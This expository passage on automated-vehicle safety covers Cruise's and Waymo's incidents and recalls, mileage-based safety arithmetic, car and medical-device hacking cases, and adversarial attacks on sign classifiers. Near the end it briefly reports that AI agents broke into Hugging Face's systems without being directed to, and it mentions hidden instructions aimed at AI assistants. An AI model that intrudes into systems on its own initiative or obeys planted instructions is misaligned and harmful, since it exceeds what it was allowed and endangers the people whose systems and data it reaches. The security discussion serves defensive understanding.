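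Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly what had happened. In some of its early communications, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and Fortune described, it told them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. That account made the software look fairly good, because another driver had caused the accident and the robotaxi had braked. Cruise left out what the car did next, which showed that its cars might be unsafe to keep on the road.

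At meetings on 3 October, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Technical problems made that part hard or impossible for some officials to see, and the staff did not describe it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their meeting.

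Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, interviewed 88 employees and contractors. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in those briefings, which is weaker than finding that everyone was candid. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. He also noted that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day written report to NHTSA. However, officials deciding in the first days whether the cars could keep running needed that information sooner.

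### Flood water and a hidden police officer

Two recalls by Waymo in 2026 show that omissions of this kind persist in much more mature systems. The first came after an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

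The software seems to have detected the water correctly but responded to it wrongly. Slowing down is enough for many hazards, such as a rough surface or a shallow puddle. Flood water is different because a car can lose control in it even at low speed, and its depth is hard to judge from the surface. The software did not treat water of unknown depth as impassable. A rule to stop or turn back, unless a map or measurement showed that the water was shallow, would have corrected this. The field for the cause is blank on the report form, so it is unclear whether Waymo had written a rule that was too lenient or trained a model on too few floods.

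As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This is quick and sensible, but it relies on predicting the flood, and a car that meets unexpected water may still have the original fault. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Traffic Technology Today reports that someone had already had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water on 4 April, over two weeks before the first incident in the recall report's chronology.

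The other recall, numbered 26E087, concerned a crash on 8 May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's account of the filing, reports that the Waymo stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, six months after the crash.

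Human drivers assume that an order to stop still applies when they can no longer see the person who gave it. Waymo's software apparently treated the order as lasting only while the officer was visible. It needed to store the order as a fact about the junction, with a condition for ending it, such as a signal to proceed. That condition must be chosen carefully, because an officer may walk away once the traffic lights are working again, and a car still waiting for a signal would block the road. One solution would be for the car to ask remote staff after a certain time.

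Waymo had already recalled its cars for moving off too soon after stopping for school buses, and for driving at speed through freeway construction zones. Even if Waymo fixes how its cars respond to hand signals, they will still have to handle other kinds of police direction. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane of a freeway to hold back traffic. When Hogan first encountered one as a driver in California, he had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

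## Testing driving software and repairing it by update

Developers can measure how often a driving system has minor crashes by letting it drive and counting them. Deaths are so rare, though, that even a long record without one shows little about the risk of a fatal crash. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe enough.

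### How many miles would be enough

Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a fleet with a death rate of *F* or worse would rarely manage *n* clean miles, so a fleet that does manage them can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below *F*. For a confidence level *C*, the distance needed is the *n* that satisfies

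(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*). Because *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and so

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, a rate *F* of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 3.0/*F*, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

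This is a minimum, because a single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would only show that the cars are no worse than the average for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an 80% chance of proving a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles.

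Some of those distances are now within reach. By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding over 4 million a week, according to company figures reported by EVwire. At that pace they would have passed 275 million in the summer. But the formula treats all of those miles as tests of one unchanging system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who pointed out that the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo changes both, so a software release that stays on the road for ten weeks collects perhaps 40 million miles before another replaces it, about a seventh of what the formula requires.

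The areas where the cars drive also change. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, cite a study of one fleet's expansion in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved into busier areas, where the expected crash rate for human drivers was over 30% above that average.

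Miles driven on an old release are some evidence of a new one's safety, since a new version usually keeps most of the code. The strength of that evidence depends on what the engineers changed, which mileage alone doesn't show. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. A release the following month made its cars start driving past stopped school buses.

### Simulation, monitors and safety standards

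Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, but doubted that all of these together could establish safety before the cars went on sale.

In simulation, a developer can replay a dangerous crossing thousands of times with different speeds and lighting, and can test every new release against every past incident. But simulation is limited by the scenarios people choose. If Uber's testers had shared its programmers' assumption that pedestrians use crossings, the software that failed in Tempe might have passed many simulated trips. Simulated sensors and drivers are also only as realistic as developers make them.

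A runtime monitor is a second, usually simpler program that checks the main one while the car is driving, much as Dietterich and Horvitz proposed. It might test whether the planned path stays clear of every detected object, and order a safe stop if it doesn't. Engineers can examine a small program more thoroughly than a large learned model. But the monitor enforces only the rules engineers gave it, and it often relies on the same sensor data as the main program. A monitor that checks for imminent collisions would let a car roll slowly past a stopped school bus, because nothing is in the car's path until a child steps out.

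Three standards set out how companies should organise this work. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken component or software that departs from its specification. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Higher ratings require more rigorous development. This works well for catching faults like the Therac-25's skipped turntable check, but it helps much less when a car perfectly follows a bad specification.

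ISO 21448 covers that gap. It addresses harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, for instance because the camera's range is too short in rain or nobody specified how the system should respond to flood water. These inadequacies are faults in the broad sense used so far, but ISO 26262 uses the word more narrowly. The team sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It redesigns the system to deal with the known hazards and searches for unknown ones on the road and in simulation. It cannot count the hazards it has not found, and estimating how many remain raises the mileage problem again.

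UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. It would support the claim with simulations, track tests and a count of real encounters, and would keep counting after launch to see whether the claim still holds. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate, and a well-organised argument can still rest on a false premise. The Therac-25 gave patients radiation overdoses even though AECL had done a formal safety analysis of it. A new release may also undermine the evidence for a claim that nobody thought it affected, so a company has to keep reviewing its safety case.

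### Waymo's record against human drivers

Once driverless cars are in service, researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by a team led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano. It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. The team calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, and matched them to the vehicle type, road types and locations of Waymo's driving.

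Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. Among the 11 crash types studied, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer crashes causing a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle also fell significantly, as did secondary crashes, and no type was significantly worse.

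Waymo has a stake in this result, but others have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reports its own study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than for people. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. That method cannot show whether crashes are rarer, but its results fit the particularly large reductions that Kusano's team found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

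The human benchmark is the weakest part of these comparisons. Around half of all crashes, and a third of injury crashes, are never reported to the police, whereas companies must report theirs. IIHS therefore had to judge which of 736 crashes of automated cars a reasonable person would have reported. It kept 22%, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* criticises both this filtering and the small samples. Both criticisms are fair, but the errors could make Waymo look worse as well as better, since a minor knock that damages an expensive sensor can make a Waymo crash reportable. Human crash rates also vary by location. On Waymo's safety page, the human rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so comparing poorly matched places could create or hide a large difference.

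Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the human driver is a "way too low" bar. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard, and it seems a reasonable one because a machine cannot get drunk. The age of the cars people drive matters less to the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest models.

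In newer figures that are not peer-reviewed, Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark over 220 million miles. The company counts that as 45 fewer crashes, which implies that about 48 were expected and three occurred. The gap is too large to be luck, but with only three crashes, the exact percentage could easily change. Deaths are rarer still, and these comparisons do not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer of them. No one can do the same calculation for other companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles.

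The peer-reviewed data also end in January 2025, and the IIHS data end in December 2024. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Both datasets therefore end before Waymo introduced the software, and began passenger service on the roads, involved in its two most persistent problems.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the software could now treat a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the way.

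This was a regression, and Waymo found it fairly quickly. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then kept going. Engineers traced the cause in October, and on the 30th a company committee decided to release a repair without waiting for the next scheduled release. Every affected car had it by 17 November. In December Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

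Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Cars still waiting for the update may account for some of these, though not for a further violation on 1 December, which the district also reported, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

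On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents had happened after the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

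NHTSA's observation is weaker evidence against the update than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled over that time. Even if the update had cut violations per mile by three-quarters, more than half of the violations would probably still have happened after it.

But Waymo's reply is weak evidence too. A citation requires a police officer or a camera to catch the car, and the first known case did not lead to a citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief telling a local news station in January that the company's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The number of violations per thousand encounters, calculated separately for each software release, would show whether the update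 had worked.

Even a complete repair of the original fault might not have ended the failures, because they can have several causes. The update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way, but a car might still pass a bus because it misses the stop arm or because a remote worker gives it a wrong answer. Parents and regulators care about the failure whatever its cause, and a recall removes only a particular fault.

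### Freeway construction zones

The second problem came back after a repair, much as the first had. The dates below come from Waymo's summer filing with NHTSA and later accounts in Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
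| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the fleet, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| From 1 October | Cars enter closed freeway lanes again, 11 of them by the time of the next recall |
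| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating domain to keep cars away from freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three cars drive through coned-off sections |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering about 4,500 vehicles, with the remedy still in development |

Officials and the company seem to disagree about one of these dates. A spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles dated an incident with three cars to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If the three entries dated 9 November were a separate incident, or if 9 November is the correct date, the interim restriction failed within three days.

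The spring incidents had more than one cause. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo wrote, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The priority problem resembles the one with school buses, where a sensible rule also overrode a more important one. The rule was to keep away from hazards in the first case and not to block a bus in the second. Engineers can correct the ranking for situations that have come up, but a car with many such rules will meet combinations that nobody has ranked. Waymo attributed the autumn entries to "unusual circumstances", which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

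The June update went beyond those cases by improving the car's recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making the car slow down when it detected a possible one. Waymo also provided more help from remote staff. Slowing down and remote help were good backups because they could limit the harm when recognition failed. But Waymo had little chance to see whether the repair worked on the road before relying on it.

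Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a rough idea of how long that would have taken. All of Waymo's cars run the same software, so several can make the same mistake at the same closure, as probably happened on 18 May. It is therefore safer to count days with an incident than cars. The filing lists three such days in about six months of freeway service, or one every two months. The formula divides 3.0 by that rate, which gives six months. Waymo would have needed that long without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. The cars were entering closed lanes again just over three months after the June update. Track tests and simulated closures could have provided stronger evidence sooner, provided that they included the closures the cars would meet on the road.

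California's restriction covers carrying passengers and driverless testing on freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It also cited the car that tried to pass a rolling roadblock on 6 November. Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt. It suspended freeway service in other states too and continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

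### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

Waymo's injury record and its record at construction zones can both be accurate, because a rare situation barely affects an average over all miles. The company's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.9 for human drivers. If its cars kept up their pace of 4 million miles a week, they drove roughly 22 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers about 86.

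The 11 cars that entered a closed lane injured no one, so these entries did not affect the injury statistic. If each car had injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen to 26, still about 70% below the human figure. The injury statistic would have remained excellent even though the cars were hurting road workers at an unacceptable rate.

A growing fleet can also have more crashes in total even as its crash rate falls. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. A failure that happens once every two million miles would occur about once a week in a fleet driving two million miles a week, and about twice a week once the fleet doubled, even if the software got no worse.

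The average is still the right figure for judging whether these cars make a city better off, and on present evidence they probably do. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether they should drive through freeway construction zones. California's decision to close the freeways to Waymo but leave surface streets open reflects this difference. To lift the restriction, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which more miles on surface streets cannot provide.

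## Cyberattacks through networks and accounts

A crash rate describes how a car performs when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker looks for conditions that make the car fail and creates them, perhaps in many cars at once. Millions of miles without a successful attack are therefore weak evidence that a car will withstand the next attack. Some attackers send false signals to sensors or hide instructions in text that an AI assistant will read. Others get in through a network connection or a customer's account.

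### From a network connection to the brakes

A car contains many small computers. One may run the radio and navigation screen, while others control the brakes, steering and transmission. They exchange short messages over shared wiring, usually a type called a CAN bus. A basic CAN bus has no way to verify where a message came from, so a brake controller that receives a correctly formed command will normally carry it out, even if the command came from the radio.

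An intruder first needs an entry point, a computer that accepts connections from outside, for example over the mobile phone network. The intruder must then reach a computer that can write to the car's bus and send commands that look like those of a legitimate controller. An actuator, such as the motor that helps turn the wheels, carries them out. A defender can stop the attack at any of these steps. The possible damage depends on how many of the car's controls can be operated electronically, which in a driverless car is all of them.

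Researchers had been sending their own commands over car networks since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access to the vehicle. Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* by remotely controlling some functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The objection was already out of date, because a 2011 paper, cited by CERT/CC (a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws), had described remote control of a car's physical functions. The Jeep demonstration got far more attention, probably because a Wired journalist was driving the Jeep on a highway at the time.

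The two researchers got in through the Jeep's entertainment system. According to CERT/CC, some of these systems accepted connections over Sprint's mobile network, so an attacker needed access to that network but not to the car. Fortune (2015) reported that commands could pass from the entertainment system to the steering, brakes and transmission. The researchers cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*.

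Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles on 23 July 2015. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) records that the phone company had closed the open connection the day before, which Fiat Chrysler said immediately ended the long-range risk. The fault was still in the radios, and someone nearby might have exploited it over a short-range wireless link. The company mailed owners a USB drive with new software to remove the fault.

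NHTSA had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file, only the demonstration. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reported that Fiat Chrysler also said nobody had ever hacked one of its vehicles remotely without authorisation in the real world. The claim is probably true, but the company could not be sure, because a crash caused by a hacker could look like a driver's mistake unless someone examined the car's computers afterwards.

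### Company servers and customer accounts

Manufacturers have since given customers remote access to their cars through phone apps, which also gives attackers an easier way in. When an owner taps "unlock", the app contacts the company's server, which checks the account and relays the command to the car. The car accepts commands from the server, so anyone who can get past the server's checks or take over an account on it can send the same commands as the owner without finding any fault in the car.

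The security researcher Sam Curry and his friends became interested in hacking cars after they accidentally set off the horns and headlights of a fleet of electric scooters. *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* recounts how they realised that nearly every car from the previous five years had similar remote functions. In June 2024, Curry and others found that they could take over these functions in Kia cars using only the licence plate number. The attack took about 30 seconds and worked even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's connected service. According to *Hacking Kia*, an attacker could typically locate, unlock and start the car and sound its horn, and on some models could also use the cameras.

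The same methods did not work on Subaru's customer app. Curry and a colleague, Shubham Shah, then looked for websites meant for Subaru's employees, and in November 2024 they found one with much weaker login checks. It gave them access to essentially every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start and stop cars, and see a year of each car's movements to within five metres. With a friend's permission they unlocked her car, and she received no notification. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry saw a deeper problem in the staff's broad access. An employee in Texas may look up a California car owner's billing details as part of their ordinary work, so an intruder doing the same thing doesn't stand out.

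Dealers' systems can give users similar powers. InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections* summarises a 2025 conference talk about a researcher who created an administrator account covering the whole country on one carmaker's dealer platform.

In 2026 Shah and Curry got into the login servers of two more car brands, which they agreed not to name, through an administrator's page that still had its default password. Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* reports that they could have logged in to any customer account on the affected systems, and that they unlocked and started a test car with its owner present. The owner's app would have kept working normally, and the researchers could have diverted its notifications.

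None of this gave them control of the steering or the brakes. El Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*, a report in Arabic, states this explicitly for the 2026 case. The Jeep attack was much more dangerous for someone in a moving car. But a car's location and an unlocked door are more useful to a thief or a stalker, who needs no engineering knowledge once somebody else has built the tool.

Curry reports that nobody had used the Kia and Subaru faults maliciously before the companies fixed them, and that Kia had checked. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 case. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the researchers, in their accounts, neither report any misuse nor say whether anyone looked for it.

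Criminals have kept people from driving without breaking into their cars. Intoxalock makes a breath-testing device that courts require some convicted drunk drivers to use before their cars will start. The device needs recalibrating every two or three months, and the car won't start if a recalibration is missed, according to Pplware's *Milhares de carros ficaram parados devido a um simples ataque cibernético*. On 14 March 2026 attackers flooded Intoxalock's servers with requests, and its systems were down for about a week. Thousands of people could not drive, according to Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026).

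That rule makes sense for keeping drunk drivers off the road, but it also meant that drivers couldn't start their cars unless one company's servers were working. Intoxalock gave most users ten extra days. WSOC-TV's *Intoxalock cyberattack disrupts DUI devices, data remains safe* (2026) lists four states where the extension was not available. A longer automatic grace period during server outages would have reduced safety only slightly.

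### Why a robotaxi fleet can fail all at once

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of suddenly stopping on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one car stops each day and a tow truck removes it. If they all have the same cause, no cars stop for nearly three years on average, and then all 1,000 stop together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but 1,000 cars stopping together can block ambulances across a city.

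A small example occurred in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road. Some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, as Singh noted in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so most of the fleet may have been unaffected.

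Nobody has presented evidence that this was an attack. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, and that other vehicles ran into the back of some of them. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the explanation is right, an attacker could have produced the same result by blocking the connection, much as the attackers did to Intoxalock. A draft Chinese standard would require a car's own software to handle a loss of contact.

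An intruder in the company's systems could do more than cut a connection, depending on which channel they reached. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Ed Markey argued that Waymo's use of staff abroad to advise its cars could create "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities" (Tangermann, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). Waymo responded that the car is independently in control and can refuse guidance it assesses as unsafe (Colorado Politics, *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?*, 2026).

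This works well for remote assistance, because the car would still brake for a pedestrian even if an intruder posing as a member of staff gave it bad advice. But it doesn't cover the update channel, because new software can change what the car treats as unsafe. Updates can also spread very quickly. Waymo's interim update after the San Antonio flood reached every affected car the same day, according to the dates in Fox News' *Waymo vehicles 'putting American lives at risk,' source warns* and Waymo's recall filing.

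A company can limit the damage by requiring several people to approve a release and by sending it to a few cars first. Releasing in stages would also help catch regressions like the one with school buses. However, it delays repairs for dangerous faults, which a company wants to send to the whole fleet immediately.

### Pacemakers, monitors and hospitals

Patients cannot stop using a vulnerable pacemaker while they wait for a repair, as they could with a car. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall to update the built-in software of Abbott pacemakers because someone nearby with suitable equipment might have been able to change the pacing or run down the battery. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which carried a small risk of making the device malfunction. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack, so doctors and patients had to weigh the known risk of the update against a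 risk of attack that nobody could measure.

In January 2025 the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about patient monitors made by the Chinese company Contec. The monitors' software contained a backdoor and sent patient data to an outside internet address. An intruder might also have been able to make a monitor show false readings, which could lead a nurse to give the wrong treatment or none. The agencies knew of no injuries. No software fix was available at the time, and the FDA advised users to disconnect the monitors from the network and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring.

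Hospitals have suffered harm from attacks that weren't aimed at medical devices. In a ransomware attack, criminals make an organisation's files unreadable and demand money to restore them. Hospital staff lose access to test results, records and appointment lists. Researchers comparing US hospitals before and during such attacks have found that the hospitals treated fewer patients, and that patients already there when the attack began were more likely to die. Neighbouring emergency departments also became more crowded. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust concluded that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death.

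There appears to be no confirmed case of someone being injured because a hacker remotely attacked their implant or the moving car they were in. This may be partly because such attacks are hard to detect, but criminals also have little to gain from them, since they can demand millions from a hospital without attacking patients' implants. Robotaxis could change this, because a criminal who could stop a whole fleet could demand a ransom from its owner.

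### The defences and the rules

The Jeep case shows that a car's radio should not be able to send commands to the brakes. Engineers can put the entertainment system and the driving controls on separate networks, joined by a gateway that passes only certain messages. But the separation is never complete, because some commands have to cross it. An app that unlocks the doors needs a path to the locks, and a robotaxi has to receive its destination from outside.

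Digital signatures protect a car's software updates from tampering. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code from the new software, and the car checks the code with a matching public key before installing anything. If an attacker has changed even one character, the check fails. But the signature shows only who approved the software, not whether the software is good, and it offers no protection if an intruder can use the company's signing system.

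Both defences work better when people outside the company look for mistakes. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a vulnerability privately and publishes it after the repair, as Curry did with Kia and Subaru. This practice depends a good deal on goodwill. Shah said he and Curry received neither payment nor official recognition for the 2026 findings, according to El Balad.

Regulators have begun to require much of this work. UN Regulation 155 obliges manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and UN Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. The European Union and Japan will not approve a new model unless it complies with both, but the United States has not adopted either. The engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 gives more detail on how to list the ways an attacker could cause harm, rate each one, choose defences, and keep checking after launch. Section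 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker of a new networked medical device to give the FDA a plan for finding and repairing vulnerabilities after sale, along with a list of the device's software components.

These rules mostly take effect when a company seeks approval for a product. They do much less for older monitors already on hospital wards or equipment added to a car later. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that car dealers, mainly in Southern California, fitted at least 2.2 million cars with an anti-theft device that makes them easier to steal. All the devices of one brand used the same secret key. Once researchers had worked out the key, they could unlock any of the cars over Bluetooth from about five yards away, or stop a parked car from starting.

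### AI-assisted discovery and slow repairs

AI has begun to help people find faults of this kind. While investigating one carmaker's Australian systems in 2026, Shah tried by hand to get past a barrier and failed. He then had an OpenAI model study the login software's source code, which produced an approach that worked, according to TecnoAndroid's *Auto connesse*. This is only one case, and a skilled researcher might have found the approach without AI, given more time. However, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could also break into a company's systems without anyone directing them to.

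Defenders can use the same tools on their own code, so faster discovery does not automatically favour attackers. Who benefits depends on how quickly a repair reaches the product after somebody finds the fault, and this varies enormously. The Jeep figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) and its 2017 successor.

| Product | Who has to act | How long the repair took |
|---|---|---|
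| Login servers of two car brands, 2026 | The companies | About two hours after the report |
| Subaru's employee website, 2024 | The company | About 16 hours after the report |
| Jeep and related models, 2015 | Each owner, or a dealer | 38% of vehicles after three months, 80% after a year, 98.6% after two years |
| Dealer-fitted anti-theft devices, 2026 | Each owner, through an app | Available since 20 July |

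Suppose AI tools cut the time attackers need to find and exploit a fault from a year to a month. If the company can repair its server within hours of a report, it has a good chance of fixing the fault before attackers can exploit it, provided a friendly researcher finds it first. Well over half the Jeeps would still have had the fault when attackers were ready, and nearly 20,000 still had it after two years. The phone company's quick action mattered so much because it protected owners who had taken no action themselves.

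A software fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. This used to take considerable skill. The UC San Diego team withheld the details of its method so that thieves could not copy it, but that protection will weaken as AI models get better at analysing software.

Many car owners don't know they have one of the anti-theft devices, because it stays active even when the buyer declines to pay for it. Removing it requires opening the dashboard and cutting wires connected to the ignition. For future devices, the UC San Diego researchers suggest requiring the owner to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect. A thief outside a locked car then couldn't connect a phone, even after working out the secret key.

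## False signals to cameras and other sensors

An attacker may be able to make an automated car brake, or fail to brake, without breaking into a computer system. An adversarial input, such as a sticker on a stop sign, reaches the driving software through the camera along with everything else in view, so passwords and digital signatures can't keep it out.

### How an adversarial input works

Sign-recognition software usually contains a classifier, a neural network *f* that takes a picture *x* and gives each type of sign a score. During training, a "loss" *J* measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label *y*, and developers adjust the network to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large. If *δ* is the change to the picture and *D* is the set of changes the attacker allows, for example those too faint for a person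 to notice, the attacker looks for

max over *δ* in *D* of *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

Changing one pixel slightly has almost no effect on the scores. But thousands of slight changes that all push a score in the same direction can add up to a different answer.

A change that works on one image file will often fail on a road. The sign grows in the picture as the car approaches, the angle and light vary, and a camera may not pick up faint alterations. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a single change that works on average over many such conditions. They also wanted a particular wrong answer, *z*, so they minimised the loss for *z* instead of maximising the loss for *y*:

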